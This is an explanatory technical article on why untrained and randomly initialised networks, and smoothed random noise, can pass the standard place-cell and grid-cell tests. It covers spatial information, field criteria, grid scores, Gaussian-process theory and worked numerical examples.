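# Place-like and grid-like tuning in untrained and randomly initialised networks

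## Place cells, grid cells and the scores used to find them

Some neurons in the mammalian brain fire mainly when the animal is in particular places. Artificial neural networks, which are programs built from simple connected units, can also contain units whose activity depends on position. Researchers have often taken such units as a sign that a network has learned a representation of space, but untrained networks also contain units that pass the usual tests for place cells. Smoothed random noise can pass the usual test for grid cells, and this is so far the main evidence against that test.

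### The cells and their artificial counterparts

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus, a brain structure critical for learning and memory, that fires at a high rate in a small part of the environment, called its place field, and at a much lower rate elsewhere. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues describe an especially clear place cell, which they recorded for 29 minutes while a rat looked for food pellets in a cylinder 76 cm across. The cell fired more than 10 times per second inside its field, compared with an average of 1.3 times per second over the whole session. Other place cells have fields elsewhere, in no systematic arrangement, and one cell can have several fields in a large space.

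Grid cells are found in the medial entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus and sends signals to it. A grid cell has many firing fields, arranged at the corners of a triangular lattice that covers the whole floor, so each field has six nearest neighbours at roughly equal distances. Grid cells in the same group share a spacing and an orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one group to the next. John O'Keefe discovered place cells in 1971, and May-Britt and Edvard Moser discovered grid cells in 2005, according to Scientific American's *The Map in Your Mind*. The Nobel Assembly (2014) awarded all three the prize in medicine for finding the cells of "a positioning system in the brain". The system also includes border cells, which fire along one or more walls of an enclosure, and head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way,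 wherever it stands.

Modellers had long built grid cells into artificial circuits by choosing the connections carefully. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, instead trained a recurrent network of 100 units, in which each unit's activity at one moment feeds into the activity of the others at the next. The network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to output the animal's coordinates. This task is called path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. After training, some units were active at places arranged in a regular lattice, others along walls or in bands. The lattices tended to be rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones.

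In the same year, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a larger network on path integration, but its readout target (the coding of position that a network must learn to output) was the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Of the 512 units in the layer before the output, 129 passed their test for grid cells. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, dropped position from the target. They trained a 2,048-unit network to predict what a simulated animal will sense next, and after training they counted 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones.

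"Place-like" and "grid-like" mean here only that a unit passes a stated test, not that it has a particular function. Counts of these units therefore depend on the tests, which came from animal recordings. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), a typical example, takes its whole procedure for finding grid-like units "directly from the field of neurophysiology".

### From a path to a rate map

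A program first moves a simulated animal around an arena, commonly a square with 2.2 m sides, in a random walk that turns gradually and avoids the walls. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the animal picks a new target speed with probability 0.2 and a new target direction with probability 0.1 at each 50 ms step, then gradually adjusts towards them. The network receives what the animal would sense along the way, and the program records every unit's activity together with the animal's position.

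The analyst then divides the arena into small square bins and computes each unit's mean activity while the animal was in each bin. The result is a rate map, usually drawn as a heat map. Banino and colleagues used a 32 by 32 grid of bins, each about 7 cm wide. For a real neuron, the analyst divides the number of spikes in each bin by the time the animal spent there.

Many analysts then smooth the map by replacing each bin's value with a weighted average of its surroundings, because an animal visits some bins only briefly and the raw values are noisy. In *Estimating neuronal firing density*, Grieves (2023) simulated place cells with known fields and found that the map's accuracy depends on bin size, smoothing width and recording time. Grieves also found that researchers mostly choose the settings by eye, though often sensibly. Artificial units need less smoothing because a simulated animal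 can walk indefinitely, and Banino and colleagues used none. Smoothing turns even independent random values into compact bumps about as wide as the smoothing kernel, so two networks' scores are not comparable if their rate maps were smoothed to different widths.

Studies also differ in when they make the maps. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, train the network fully, then run it along long paths to make the maps. Wang and colleagues build theirs during training, as a running average with an effective memory of about 200 updates. An untrained network has no updates to average over, so a fair comparison with a trained network would need maps made with the weights of both held fixed.

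### Spatial information and place fields

The oldest of the scores measures how much a unit's activity tells about position. Write pᵢ for the fraction of time the animal spends in bin i, rᵢ for the unit's mean activity there, and r for its mean activity overall. The spatial information is

I = Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ / r) log₂(rᵢ / r)

in bits per spike. Take a unit that is active at a constant rate in a tenth of the arena and silent elsewhere, with the animal spending equal time everywhere. Inside the field the activity is ten times the average, so the field contributes 0.1 × 10 × log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, and the silent bins contribute nothing. By the same arithmetic a unit active in half the arena carries 1 bit and a unit active in a quarter carries 2. The rat's place cell described above came to 1.82 bits, the same as constant activity over 28% of the floor.

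Skaggs and colleagues derived the formula by treating the neuron as a communication channel with position as input and spikes as output. They took a time window so short that the neuron fires at most once, wrote down the mutual information between the bin and the spike, and kept only the largest terms. This gives bits per second, and dividing by the mean firing rate gives bits per spike. Artificial units mostly have continuous activity instead of spikes, so for them the score is better read as an index of how concentrated the activity is. The formula also requires non-negative activity, since a negative ratio has no logarithm. Cueva and Wei's units range from −1 to 1, so one would have to shift or rectify their activity first. A shift can greatly reduce the score. If the unit in the example had activity 1 in its field and 0.5 everywhere else, its spatial information would fall from 3.3 bits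 to 0.04.

The formula also ignores where the active bins are, which is a more serious weakness for finding place cells. The score is still 3.3 bits if the active tenth of the arena is scattered over a hundred separate specks. Many studies therefore also test the fields themselves. Wang and colleagues first require more than 0.2 bits, a lenient threshold that a unit evenly active over 87% of the arena reaches. They then mark every bin where activity exceeds 30% of the unit's maximum and treat each connected patch of marked bins as one field. A place-like unit must have fewer than three fields, and the largest must hold at least 35% of the unit's total activity.

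Other tests limit the area of the field instead, and one used on image-recognition networks accepts fields from ten bins up to half the arena. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same unit. A broad hump over 40% of the floor meets the area limit, though few people would identify it as a place cell by eye. But a real place cell with four fields in a large room fails the test that Wang and colleagues use.

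### The grid score

A triangular lattice is harder to measure than to see, because its spacing and orientation differ from cell to cell. The standard method first removes the lattice's position by computing a spatial autocorrelogram. The analyst moves a copy of the rate map over the original and, for every possible shift, computes the correlation between the two over the bins where they overlap. The autocorrelogram plots this correlation against the shift. It always has a peak of 1 at the centre, where the shift is zero. For a grid cell, six more peaks surround the centre, because a triangular lattice matches itself when shifted by one spacing in any of six directions.

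To turn this picture into a number, the analyst cuts out a ring that contains the six peaks and leaves out the central one, rotates the ring, and correlates it with its unrotated self. If ρ₆₀ is the correlation after a 60-degree turn, and so on for other angles, then

grid score = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

A ring of six evenly spaced peaks lines up with itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but at 30, 90 or 150 degrees the peaks fall into the gaps. Suppose the ring's correlation with its rotated copy is 0.7 at 60 and 120 degrees, −0.2 at 30 and 150, and 0.1 at 90. The score is 0.7 minus the highest correlation at the other three angles, so 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A square lattice lines up with itself at 90 degrees, so its score cannot be above zero however regular it is, and the rectangular lattices that Cueva and Wei found in square arenas would mostly fail the test.

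Only three of the five correlations are distinct. A shift to the left gives the same correlation as an equal shift to the right, so every autocorrelogram looks the same after a half-turn. Apart from rounding, ρ₆₀ therefore equals ρ₁₂₀, and ρ₃₀ equals ρ₁₅₀. A rate map can also score well without a lattice. If it has three fields at the corners of an equilateral triangle, exactly six shifts bring one field onto another, in directions 60 degrees apart, and the autocorrelogram shows a perfect ring of six peaks. Schaeffer and colleagues point to units with this triangular symmetry and no repeating pattern, and treat the number of units above a threshold as an upper bound on the number of grid cells. Wang and colleagues exclude such units by requiring at least four fields. They also require ρ₆₀ and ρ₁₂₀ to be positive, because otherwise a ring with correlations of −0.1 at those angles and −0.5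 at the other three would score a respectable 0.4.

The grid score formula varies between studies. *Grid cells show field-to-field variability and this explains the aperiodic response* (2017), a study of recorded neurons, also allows rotations 3 and 6 degrees off the standard angles and takes the highest score over a range of ring sizes. It then adds 1.2 times the grid score to 1.55 times a measure of how sharply the activity is confined, and keeps cells whose total exceeds 1.0. The researchers chose these weights by looking for a line that separated the cells they judged too noisy or disordered from the rest.

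Thresholds vary even more. *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation* (2018) accepts any unit with a score above zero, while Schaeffer and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8.

| Study | Grid score required | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation* | above 0 | 76 of 96 units |
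| Wang and colleagues, lenient | above 0.1 | 542 of 2,048 units |
| Wang and colleagues, standard | above 0.3 | 58 of 2,048 units |
| Banino and colleagues | above 0.37 | 129 of 512 units |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 0.8 | few of the networks (one unit is enough for a network to count) |

The two rows for Wang and colleagues describe the same network, but lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the share of grid-like units from 3% to 26%. A percentage of "grid cells" therefore means little without its threshold. The count at the lower threshold is not entirely wrong, because some of the additional units have locally triangular patterns that bend near the walls.

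Banino and colleagues set their threshold of 0.37 differently. They moved the fields in each unit's rate map to random positions, keeping the local shape of each field, and scored the result. Repeating this gives a null distribution, the scores to expect if the fields had no regular arrangement. For each unit, they found the score that 95% of the shuffled maps fell below, then averaged these scores over units to get the threshold. This is better grounded than a round number, but it depends on using shuffled fields as the null. Filtered noise (random values smoothed to a chosen width) is another null and gives a different threshold.

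### Borders and head direction

Studies of animal recordings identify border cells with a score of the form (CM − DM) / (CM + DM). In *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries*, CM is the proportion of high-activity bins that lie along one wall, and DM grows with the distance of the active bins from the nearest wall. The score is close to 1 for a unit active only against a wall and close to −1 for one active only in the middle. To count as a border cell in that study, a unit must score above 0.6 and have a field that covers over 70% of the nearest wall. Some analyses of artificial networks use a simpler comparison, between mean activity in a strip along each wall and mean activity in the rest of the arena, and keep the highest of the four results. Banino and colleagues set their border threshold at 0.50, using the same shuffles as for their grid threshold.

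To measure tuning to head direction, the analyst sorts the recorded moments by the direction the animal faced, ignoring position, and averages the unit's activity for each direction. Banino and colleagues used 20 directions. Each average is treated as an arrow that points in its direction, with a length equal to the activity. The vector length is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 0 for a unit equally active in all directions and 1 for a unit active in only one. Banino and colleagues counted units above 0.47 as directional, the value that corresponded to a significance level of 1% in a standard test for uniform directions. A unit can pass this threshold without being sharply tuned, since one that is evenly active over half the circle and silent over the other half reaches 0.64.

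### Random starting weights

Every connection in a network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the error in the output. If all the weights into a layer started out equal, its units would behave identically and training would have difficulty making them differ, so programmers draw the starting weights at random, which is called random initialisation. A number called the seed fixes the draw, and different seeds give independently initialised networks of the same design.

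Researchers choose the distribution of a network's random initial weights. For the hexagonal arena, Cueva and Wei drew the weights between units from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. For square and triangular arenas, they started from a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the overall size of a pattern of activity as it passes through. Wang and colleagues also drew weights from a bell curve, then made all of a unit's outgoing weights positive (for 80% of units) or negative (for the rest), as in real neurons. They also rescaled the whole matrix so that activity neither grows out of control nor dies out too quickly.

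An untrained network is a working network whose designers chose its architecture, scale of weights and response curve, but it does its task badly. In Cueva and Wei's design, the output weights start at zero, so before training the network gives the same coordinates for every path. But its hidden units already respond to speed and direction through their random input weights.

### Tuned, trained and used

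A report of place-like or grid-like units can support three easily confused claims: the units are tuned to space, training produced the tuning, and the network uses that tuning.

The scores measure tuning, and researchers compare them with a null distribution to rule out chance. Skaggs and colleagues shifted each neuron's spikes in time relative to the rat's path 100 times, and accepted a cell if its information rate was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the average of the shifted versions. Banino and colleagues used a field shuffle to test for lattices in a similar way. Both procedures compare a unit with scrambled versions of its own activity. A unit with random weights and a stable response to position can score higher than its scrambled versions just as a trained unit can, so passing the test doesn't show where the tuning came from.

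Showing that training produced the tuning requires an untrained control, which is the same architecture with its random initial weights, given the same inputs and analysed in the same way. Banino and colleagues ran an untrained network, and its position error after 15 seconds was 91 cm, compared with 16 cm after training. This difference in performance shows that the network learned path integration, but not how many units would have passed the grid test before training. Cueva and Wei provide more direct evidence because they followed units through training. All the responses resembled those of border cells early on, and grid-like patterns appeared later, which is reasonable evidence that training shaped the grids. It is weaker evidence that training produced the border-like tuning, some of which may have been present from the start.

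Testing whether the network uses the tuning requires intervening on its units. Banino and colleagues built their trained network into an agent that navigates to a goal, and gave the agent a stored copy of the unit activity at the goal. They then silenced the quarter of the units in that copy with the highest grid scores and, for comparison, a random quarter, sparing strongly directional units. DeepMind, where most of the team worked, reports that silencing the grid-like units impaired navigation and made the agent's internal signals of distance and direction to the goal less accurate. The comparison with a random quarter rules out the possibility that losing any units would do the same damage. It does not show that the lattice pattern itself matters, since units with high grid scores might also carry more information about position for other reasons.

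Whether a network uses its spatial tuning is a separate question from whether training created that tuning. Training may produce a spatial pattern as a by-product that no later computation depends on. If an experimenter leaves all the hidden weights at their random values and can still train the output weights alone to read off position, the network is using spatial tuning that training did not create.

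## Theory: why random networks with smooth inputs have place-like fields

A network with random weights can have place-like units without any training when its inputs vary smoothly with position. What an agent senses changes gradually as it moves. An untrained network is a fixed function of what the agent senses, so each unit's activity also changes gradually with position. The random weights determine where in the arena that activity is high and where it is low. A threshold, either in the unit itself or in the analyst's definition of a field, then removes all but the highest activity, which occurs in compact patches of the arena.

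### Random weights on smooth inputs

In the simplest case, one unit adds up many inputs. Write sⱼ(x) for the strength of input j at position x and wⱼ for its random weight. The unit's total input is

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(x)

The weights stay the same while the agent moves, so f changes little between positions with nearly the same inputs. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the covariance of f at positions x and y is proportional to Σⱼ sⱼ(x)sⱼ(y), the overlap between the inputs at the two positions. The values of f are therefore uncorrelated at positions with no inputs in common.

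*Mathematical properties of Gaussian process neural code* (Mainali, 2024) works out the covariance for a hippocampal cell whose inputs are bell-shaped bumps spread evenly along a track. If each bump has standard deviation σ, the covariance at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/4σ²). In the more common form exp(−d²/2l²), the length scale l is √2σ, so bumps with a σ of 7 cm give an l of about 10 cm.

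The inputs need not look like place cells. *Time Makes Space* (Wang, Di Tullio et al., 2024) represents a room's sensory cues as smoothed random maps, each with a spatial information of only about 0.29. Each map carries little information about the agent's position, but a random sum of many such maps is just as smooth as the individual maps.

### The Gaussian-process limit

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. Its mean and its covariance function, or kernel, specify it completely. When the points lie on a surface such as a floor, it is also called a Gaussian random field.

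Random networks approach Gaussian processes because of the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many independent random terms of similar size is close to normal, almost regardless of how each term is distributed. Neal (1994) showed this for networks with one hidden layer as the number of hidden units grows. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams then derived the kernels for two common types of unit. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to networks with many layers.

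Lee and colleagues proceed one layer at a time. Suppose the units zⱼ of one layer are already independent draws from a Gaussian process. A unit in the next layer computes b + Σⱼ wⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)), where b is a random bias with variance σ_b², φ is the response curve, and each of the N weights has variance σ_w²/N. Its kernel is

K(x, y) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(y))]

The expectation depends on the layer below only through the variance at x, the variance at y and the covariance between them. A deep random network therefore converts the similarity between the sensory inputs at two positions, layer by layer, into the similarity between a unit's activity at those positions. In the limit, the units of a layer are also independent of one another, although they share all their inputs, so one wide layer provides thousands of separate draws from the same distribution of maps.

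Real networks have finite width, but if the weights come from a normal distribution, this matters only in later layers, because the summed input to the first layer is exactly Gaussian for any number of inputs. Williams expected the discrepancy to shrink with the square root of the number of hidden units. In his experiments, a network usually needed hundreds of them to predict as well as the matching Gaussian process, though ten were sometimes enough. According to *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026), networks with certain response curves become less Gaussian as the ratio of depth to width increases. A narrow network can still have place-like units, because the tests for them require compact fields, not a normal distribution. Predicting the number of fields does require the Gaussian assumption.

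### How a threshold makes fields

Before thresholding, the map f of a random unit has peaks and troughs across the whole arena. A rectifier, max(0, f − u), sets the activity to zero wherever f is below the threshold u. When u is low, the active region spreads across much of the arena. As u rises, the region breaks into separate patches around the highest peaks. Mainali shows that along a line, the part of a peak just above a high threshold is close to a parabola, so activity rises to a single maximum and falls on both sides, as in a typical place field.

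Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. Each position in the arena corresponds to a point in the space of possible sensory inputs, and these points together form a curved surface. A rectified unit divides that space with a flat boundary and is active on only one side. If the active side contains just a bulge of the surface, the unit is active in one compact patch of the arena. The researchers use this picture to explain why training rotates the boundaries into useful positions. But a randomly placed boundary can also cut off a bulge if it lies far enough out to miss most of the surface.

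The height of the threshold therefore matters. A rectified unit with zero bias is active in half the arena on average. In an arena much larger than l, such a unit carries about 1.4 bits, well above the 0.2 bits that Wang, Morris and colleagues require of a place-like unit, but its activity is spread over large connected regions. A negative bias or inhibition from other units raises the threshold, as does counting only the bins above some fraction of the unit's maximum.

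### A worked example

Take a square arena with sides of T = 1 m and a Gaussian process with mean 0, variance 1 and kernel exp(−d²/2l²), where l = 0.1 m. The correlation is then 0.61 between values 10 cm apart and 0.01 between values 30 cm apart. Let the unit be active wherever the map exceeds u = 2, which is two standard deviations above the mean.

The value at each point is normally distributed and has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2, so on average 2.3% of the floor is active, or about 228 cm².

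To count the fields, one can use a formula from Adler (2008), in *Some New Random Field Tools for Spatial Analysis*, for the expected Euler characteristic. For a region of the plane, this is the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes in them. Holes are rare at high thresholds, so it is roughly the number of fields. For a square arena, it is

[T²λ₂u / (2π)^(3/2) + 2T√λ₂ / (2π)] exp(−u²/2) + Ψ(u)

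Here λ₂ is the variance of the map's slope in any one direction, and Ψ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. For this kernel λ₂ = 1/l² = 100 per square metre, so the map typically rises or falls by one standard deviation over 10 cm.

The first term, 1.72, is the number of fields expected in one square metre of an endless floor. It grows with T²/l², the arena's area measured in squares of side l. The second term, 0.43, corrects for the edges, where the arena includes parts of fields centred outside it. The last term, 0.02, corrects for the corners. The total is 2.17 fields, each covering a little over 100 cm² on average, the area of a disc about 12 cm across.

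If the unit is either on or off, and the animal spends equal time everywhere, its spatial information is log₂(1/0.0228), or about 5.5 bits. If its activity instead increases with height above the threshold, the activity is more concentrated and its spatial information rises to about 6.0 bits. Skaggs and colleagues' especially clear place cell had 1.82 bits. An untrained unit can therefore have much more spatial information than a real place cell just because its threshold is high.

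| Threshold (standard deviations) | Expected fields, interior only | Expected fields with edges and corners | Active share of arena | Information of an on-off unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 15.9% | 2.7 bits |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 6.7% | 3.9 bits |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3% | 5.5 bits |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62% | 7.3 bits |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13% | 9.5 bits |

At low thresholds the formula undercounts fields, because neighbouring fields merge around holes and the formula subtracts one for each hole. At high thresholds most units have no field. If fields are scattered independently, which is a fair approximation when they are sparse, nearly 80% of units are silent at a threshold of 3.

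By the same approximation, at a threshold of 2 about 11% of units have no field, 25% have one and 27% have two. So about half of these random on-off units have one or two fields and would pass the field test of Wang, Morris and colleagues, which allows at most two.

Halving l to 5 cm raises the expected number of fields from 2.2 to 7.8, and doubling l to 20 cm lowers it to 0.67. The active area stays at 2.3% and the information at 5.5 bits, because neither depends on l. A random unit therefore has high spatial information because its threshold is high, but it can have few fields either because its threshold is high or because its inputs change slowly compared with the size of the arena.

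Slowly changing inputs can make up for the lack of a threshold in the unit. If a rectified unit has zero bias and an analyst counts bins above 30% of its maximum, the number of fields depends on l. With l = 10 cm, the maximum is typically about 2.6 standard deviations, which puts the cutoff at about 0.8 standard deviations. The formula then gives about six fields, so most such units would fail the test. With l = 30 cm, the same procedure gives 1.6 fields, and many units would pass, though each field would be broad.

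The expected number of fields depends on the kernel's shape as well as its length scale. *Smooth Matérn Gaussian Random Fields* (2023) gives the same formula for the Matérn family of kernels, which have an extra parameter ν for smoothness. For these kernels, λ₂ is ν/(ν − 1) divided by the squared length scale, so it approaches the value in the worked example as ν becomes large. With ν = 2.5 and l still 10 cm, the map is rougher and the expected number of fields rises from 2.2 to 3.4.

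### Generating such maps with RatInABox

Researchers can produce random spatial maps without building a network. *RatInABox, a toolkit for modelling locomotion and neuronal activity in continuous environments* (George, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) describes free Python software that simulates a moving animal and its neurons. Its built-in RandomSpatialNeurons have "smooth but, over long distances, random receptive fields". The software picks target locations across the arena, spaced no farther apart than the length scale l, which is 0.1 m by default. It draws their values from a joint normal distribution with the kernel exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between two locations. The activity at any other position is an average of these values, weighted by distance using the same kernel.

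George and colleagues use the average as a fast approximation to a true Gaussian process, but it also smooths the map a second time. With closely spaced targets and no walls nearby, this multiplies the length scale by √3 and cuts the variance to a third. A nominal l of 10 cm therefore behaves like one of about 17 cm, and the expected number of fields at two standard deviations is 0.84 instead of 2.2. Comparisons with theory should use the length scale and standard deviation measured from the maps. The software also takes walls into account when calculating distances, so a map can change abruptly across a wall.

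The toolkit also has a FeedForwardLayer, which applies random weights to the activity of other simulated cells. Its response is linear and its biases are zero by default, so a user has to choose a rectifier and give the units negative biases to produce isolated fields.

### Where the argument fails

The argument requires inputs that change little from one bin of the arena to the next. RatInABox's "one-hot" place cells break this condition, because only the cell nearest to the agent is active and the input jumps whenever a different cell becomes the nearest. Random weights then give each cell's region a value unrelated to those of its neighbours. If the regions are 10 cm squares, a threshold of 2 leaves about two active squares in the arena, which still look like compact fields. If they are 1 cm squares, the same threshold leaves about 228 active squares scattered across the arena. The information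 is 5.5 bits in both cases. Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues likewise predict that sensory experience that varies rapidly across space will disrupt place fields.

Inputs can also be too similar across the arena. Camera images from one room share much of their content, and a random bias adds the same constant to a unit's activity at every position. If half of the map's variance comes from such a constant offset, a unit whose offset is one standard deviation above average has an effective threshold of 1.8 standard deviations of its own activity across the arena. A unit whose offset is one standard deviation below average has an effective threshold of 3.8 and will almost never be active.

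Large weights cause another problem by pushing bounded response curves into saturation, where the units act like on-off switches. Williams found that for S-shaped units and large inputs, the covariance falls in proportion to the angle between two inputs, so the kernel has a sharp point at zero distance. The map is then jagged at every scale, λ₂ is infinite and the formula for the number of fields no longer applies. In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) prove that infinitely wide networks of step units have fractal field boundaries. For inputs on a two-dimensional surface, the boundary has dimension 1.5 after one hidden layer and 1.75 after two, compared with 1 for an ordinary curve and 2 for a curve that fills the surface.

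Depth can make even smooth response curves chaotic. Di Lillo and colleagues summarise each layer by a function κ that turns the correlation between two inputs into the correlation between the layer's responses to them. Each layer multiplies λ₂ by κ′(1), the slope of this function for nearly identical inputs. With a slope of 1.5, five layers raise the 1.7 interior fields of the worked example to 13, and further layers produce more and smaller fields. The number falls to 0.05 after five layers if the slope is 0.5, and every unit's map approaches a constant. Rectified networks have a slope of exactly 1 if their biases are zero and the variance of their weights is 2 divided by the layer's width.

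The formula is less secure for deep rectified layers, even at that setting. Adler's result requires a twice-differentiable map, but in the wide limit these layers produce maps that are differentiable only once. The total length of the field boundaries remains finite, but Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, reports that the number of peaks, dips and saddles kept growing with the map's resolution in simulations without the required smoothness. Counts from such layers may therefore depend on bin size.

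Recurrent networks that receive only velocity are a more basic exception, because their input does not contain position. An agent can cross the same spot at many speeds and in many directions, and an untrained network with a short memory will respond differently each time. Averaging over visits removes most of these differences and leaves a nearly flat map. Near the walls, however, an agent that avoids collisions cannot move equally in all directions, so its velocity carries some information about position. Before training, these networks should therefore show weak tuning to borders but no compact fields in the interior. Cueva and Wei observed something similar early in training, when the border-like units in a square arena appeared to form four clusters, one for each wall.

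Inputs that depend on which way the agent faces, such as camera images, create another difficulty. The unit's response is then a smooth random function of both position and heading, so it can have a clear field when the agent faces north and an unrelated one when it faces east. If eight headings give effectively independent maps, averaging over them turns the worked example's two strong fields into about 17 weak ones, each an eighth as high. A unit keeps the same field in every direction only if the inputs at each place are similar across headings, as they would be with a panoramic view, or if the network has learned to ignore heading.

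### Irregular fields and no lattice

The same theory predicts irregular fields. Mainali finds that on a long track, fields above a high threshold are so far apart that their positions are almost independent. With l = 10 cm and a threshold of 2, fields average 11 cm in length and the gaps between them average 4.5 m, while correlations in the map become negligible within about 30 cm. In two dimensions, field areas approximately follow an exponential distribution, so one field in ten is more than 2.3 times the average size and one in ten is less than about a tenth of the average. Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak (2025), in *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities*, compare real place fields with thresholded random functions of this kind.

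A grid cell needs order over much longer distances, since the position of one field has to determine the positions of fields several spacings away. The kernel in the worked example cannot provide this order, because it has no second peak to set a spacing and is the same in all directions, so it sets no orientation. Mainali describes a measure of regularity along a line that is 1 for a pure wave and approaches 0 for very irregular functions, and this kernel scores 0.58. Units in a wide random layer are also nearly independent, so even if one had regularly spaced fields, its neighbours would not share its spacing and orientation, whereas neighbouring grid cells in the brain do.

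These predictions apply to averages over many random maps. The average autocorrelogram has a single round peak at the centre, with no ring of six peaks around it, but a single map with only a few fields can still have roughly hexagonal symmetry by chance.

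## Grid scores of filtered noise

Researchers use filtered noise to find out how often a map gets a high grid score by chance. They generate many random maps about as smooth as a network's rate maps, score them with the same code and compare the two sets of scores. If the network's units score no higher than the noise, their grid scores are not evidence of a lattice.

Maps of filtered noise are close to Gaussian random fields, as are the maps of units in a wide untrained layer with smooth inputs. If the two kinds of map have the same covariance, they have the same distribution of grid scores. This does not apply to untrained recurrent networks that receive only velocity.

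### Building the noise

The analyst draws an independent random value for every bin of the arena and smooths the resulting map to a chosen width. If the network's units cannot have negative activity, the analyst sets the map's negative values to zero. The analyst then scores the map with the same code used for the network's rate maps, keeping the same number of bins and the same rule for choosing the ring.

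The distribution of the initial values has little effect on the grid score, because each smoothed value averages many of them and is therefore close to normal. Adding a constant to the map or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the score, because the score uses only correlations. Inverting the map does not change it either, so three dips at the corners of an equilateral triangle score as high as three peaks. Rectifying the noise removes this symmetry between dips and peaks, because it flattens the dips and keeps the peaks.

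Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, made noise by giving random strengths to all waves at least 16 pixels long, adding them up and cutting out maps of 40 by 40 pixels. No wave completes more than 2.5 cycles from one side of a map to the other. If the map represents an arena with 2.2 m sides, the shortest wave is 88 cm long. Standard formulas for Gaussian random fields give about four peaks per map, not counting any on the edges, and about 20 independent numbers are enough to describe the whole map.

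The sharp cutoff at 16 pixels gives the peaks a weak preferred spacing of about half the arena, though no preferred direction. In the average autocorrelogram of this noise, the correlation falls to −0.13 at a shift of 13 pixels and rises again to 0.06 at 21 pixels. Noise smoothed with a bell-shaped kernel has no second rise, so Sorscher and colleagues' noise may set a slightly higher baseline for grid scores than bell-smoothed noise with the same number of peaks.

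### Three fields at the corners of a triangle

If a rate map has three bell-shaped fields, each with a standard deviation of 12 cm, centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle with 80 cm sides, its autocorrelogram has the same ring of six peaks that a lattice would give. The peaks are 80 cm from the autocorrelogram's centre.

The score depends on which ring the analyst cuts out. *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* uses a ring that starts at half the distance to the nearest of the six outer peaks and ends at one and a half times the distance to the farthest. For the three fields, the ring runs from 40 to 120 cm. If one ignores the effect of the walls, the ring's correlation with its rotated copy is 1 at 60 and 120 degrees and about −0.19 at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. The grid score is therefore about 1.2, although the map has no repeating pattern.

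That is a very high score on a scale that runs from −2 to 2. In *Modeling the influence of optic flow on grid cell firing*, the simulated data could score at most 1.7. *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries*, a study of rats, used several selection steps to identify 758 rate maps as grid maps. Those maps scored 1.26 on average, and 95% scored above 0.68. A map with three well-placed fields therefore looks like a typical grid cell's map when judged by its grid score alone.

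An uneven triangle can still score well. If one field moves 20 cm farther from the other two, a quarter of the original spacing, the score falls to roughly 0.6, still well above the threshold of 0.37 that Banino and colleagues used. If the fields are half as wide, with a standard deviation of 6 cm, the same uneven triangle scores only about 0.3. Smoothing this map with a bell-shaped kernel of about 10 cm doubles the width of the fields and raises the score above the threshold, without moving the fields.

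### Few peaks, small arenas and smoothing

When a map has two fields, only two shifts bring one onto the other, and the grid score is near zero or below. A map with n fields has n(n − 1) such shifts, so four fields give 12 and ten fields give 90. In a lattice, many of these shifts coincide and add up to six strong peaks. Ten randomly placed fields spread 90 weak peaks over the autocorrelogram, and six of them are unlikely to stand out in the right directions. High scores by chance should therefore be most common when a map has just a few fields.

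The number of peaks depends on the smoothing and the size of the arena. Smoothing independent values with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation s gives an expected A / (4√3πs²) peaks in an area A, or about A / (22s²). This count includes peaks of any height but excludes those on the edges.

| Standard deviation of the kernel | Peaks in an arena with 2.2 m sides | Peaks in an arena with 1 m sides |
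|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 89 | 18 |
| 10 cm | 22 | 4.6 |
| 20 cm | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 30 cm | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A 10 cm kernel leaves 22 peaks in the larger arena, which rarely form a hexagon by chance. In the smaller arena it leaves between four and five, which do so more often. A 20 cm kernel has a similar effect in the larger arena. Very wide kernels make accidental hexagons less likely again, because a map with one peak has no ring. An analyst can therefore raise a network's grid scores by smoothing its maps more heavily or testing it in a smaller arena, without changing the network.

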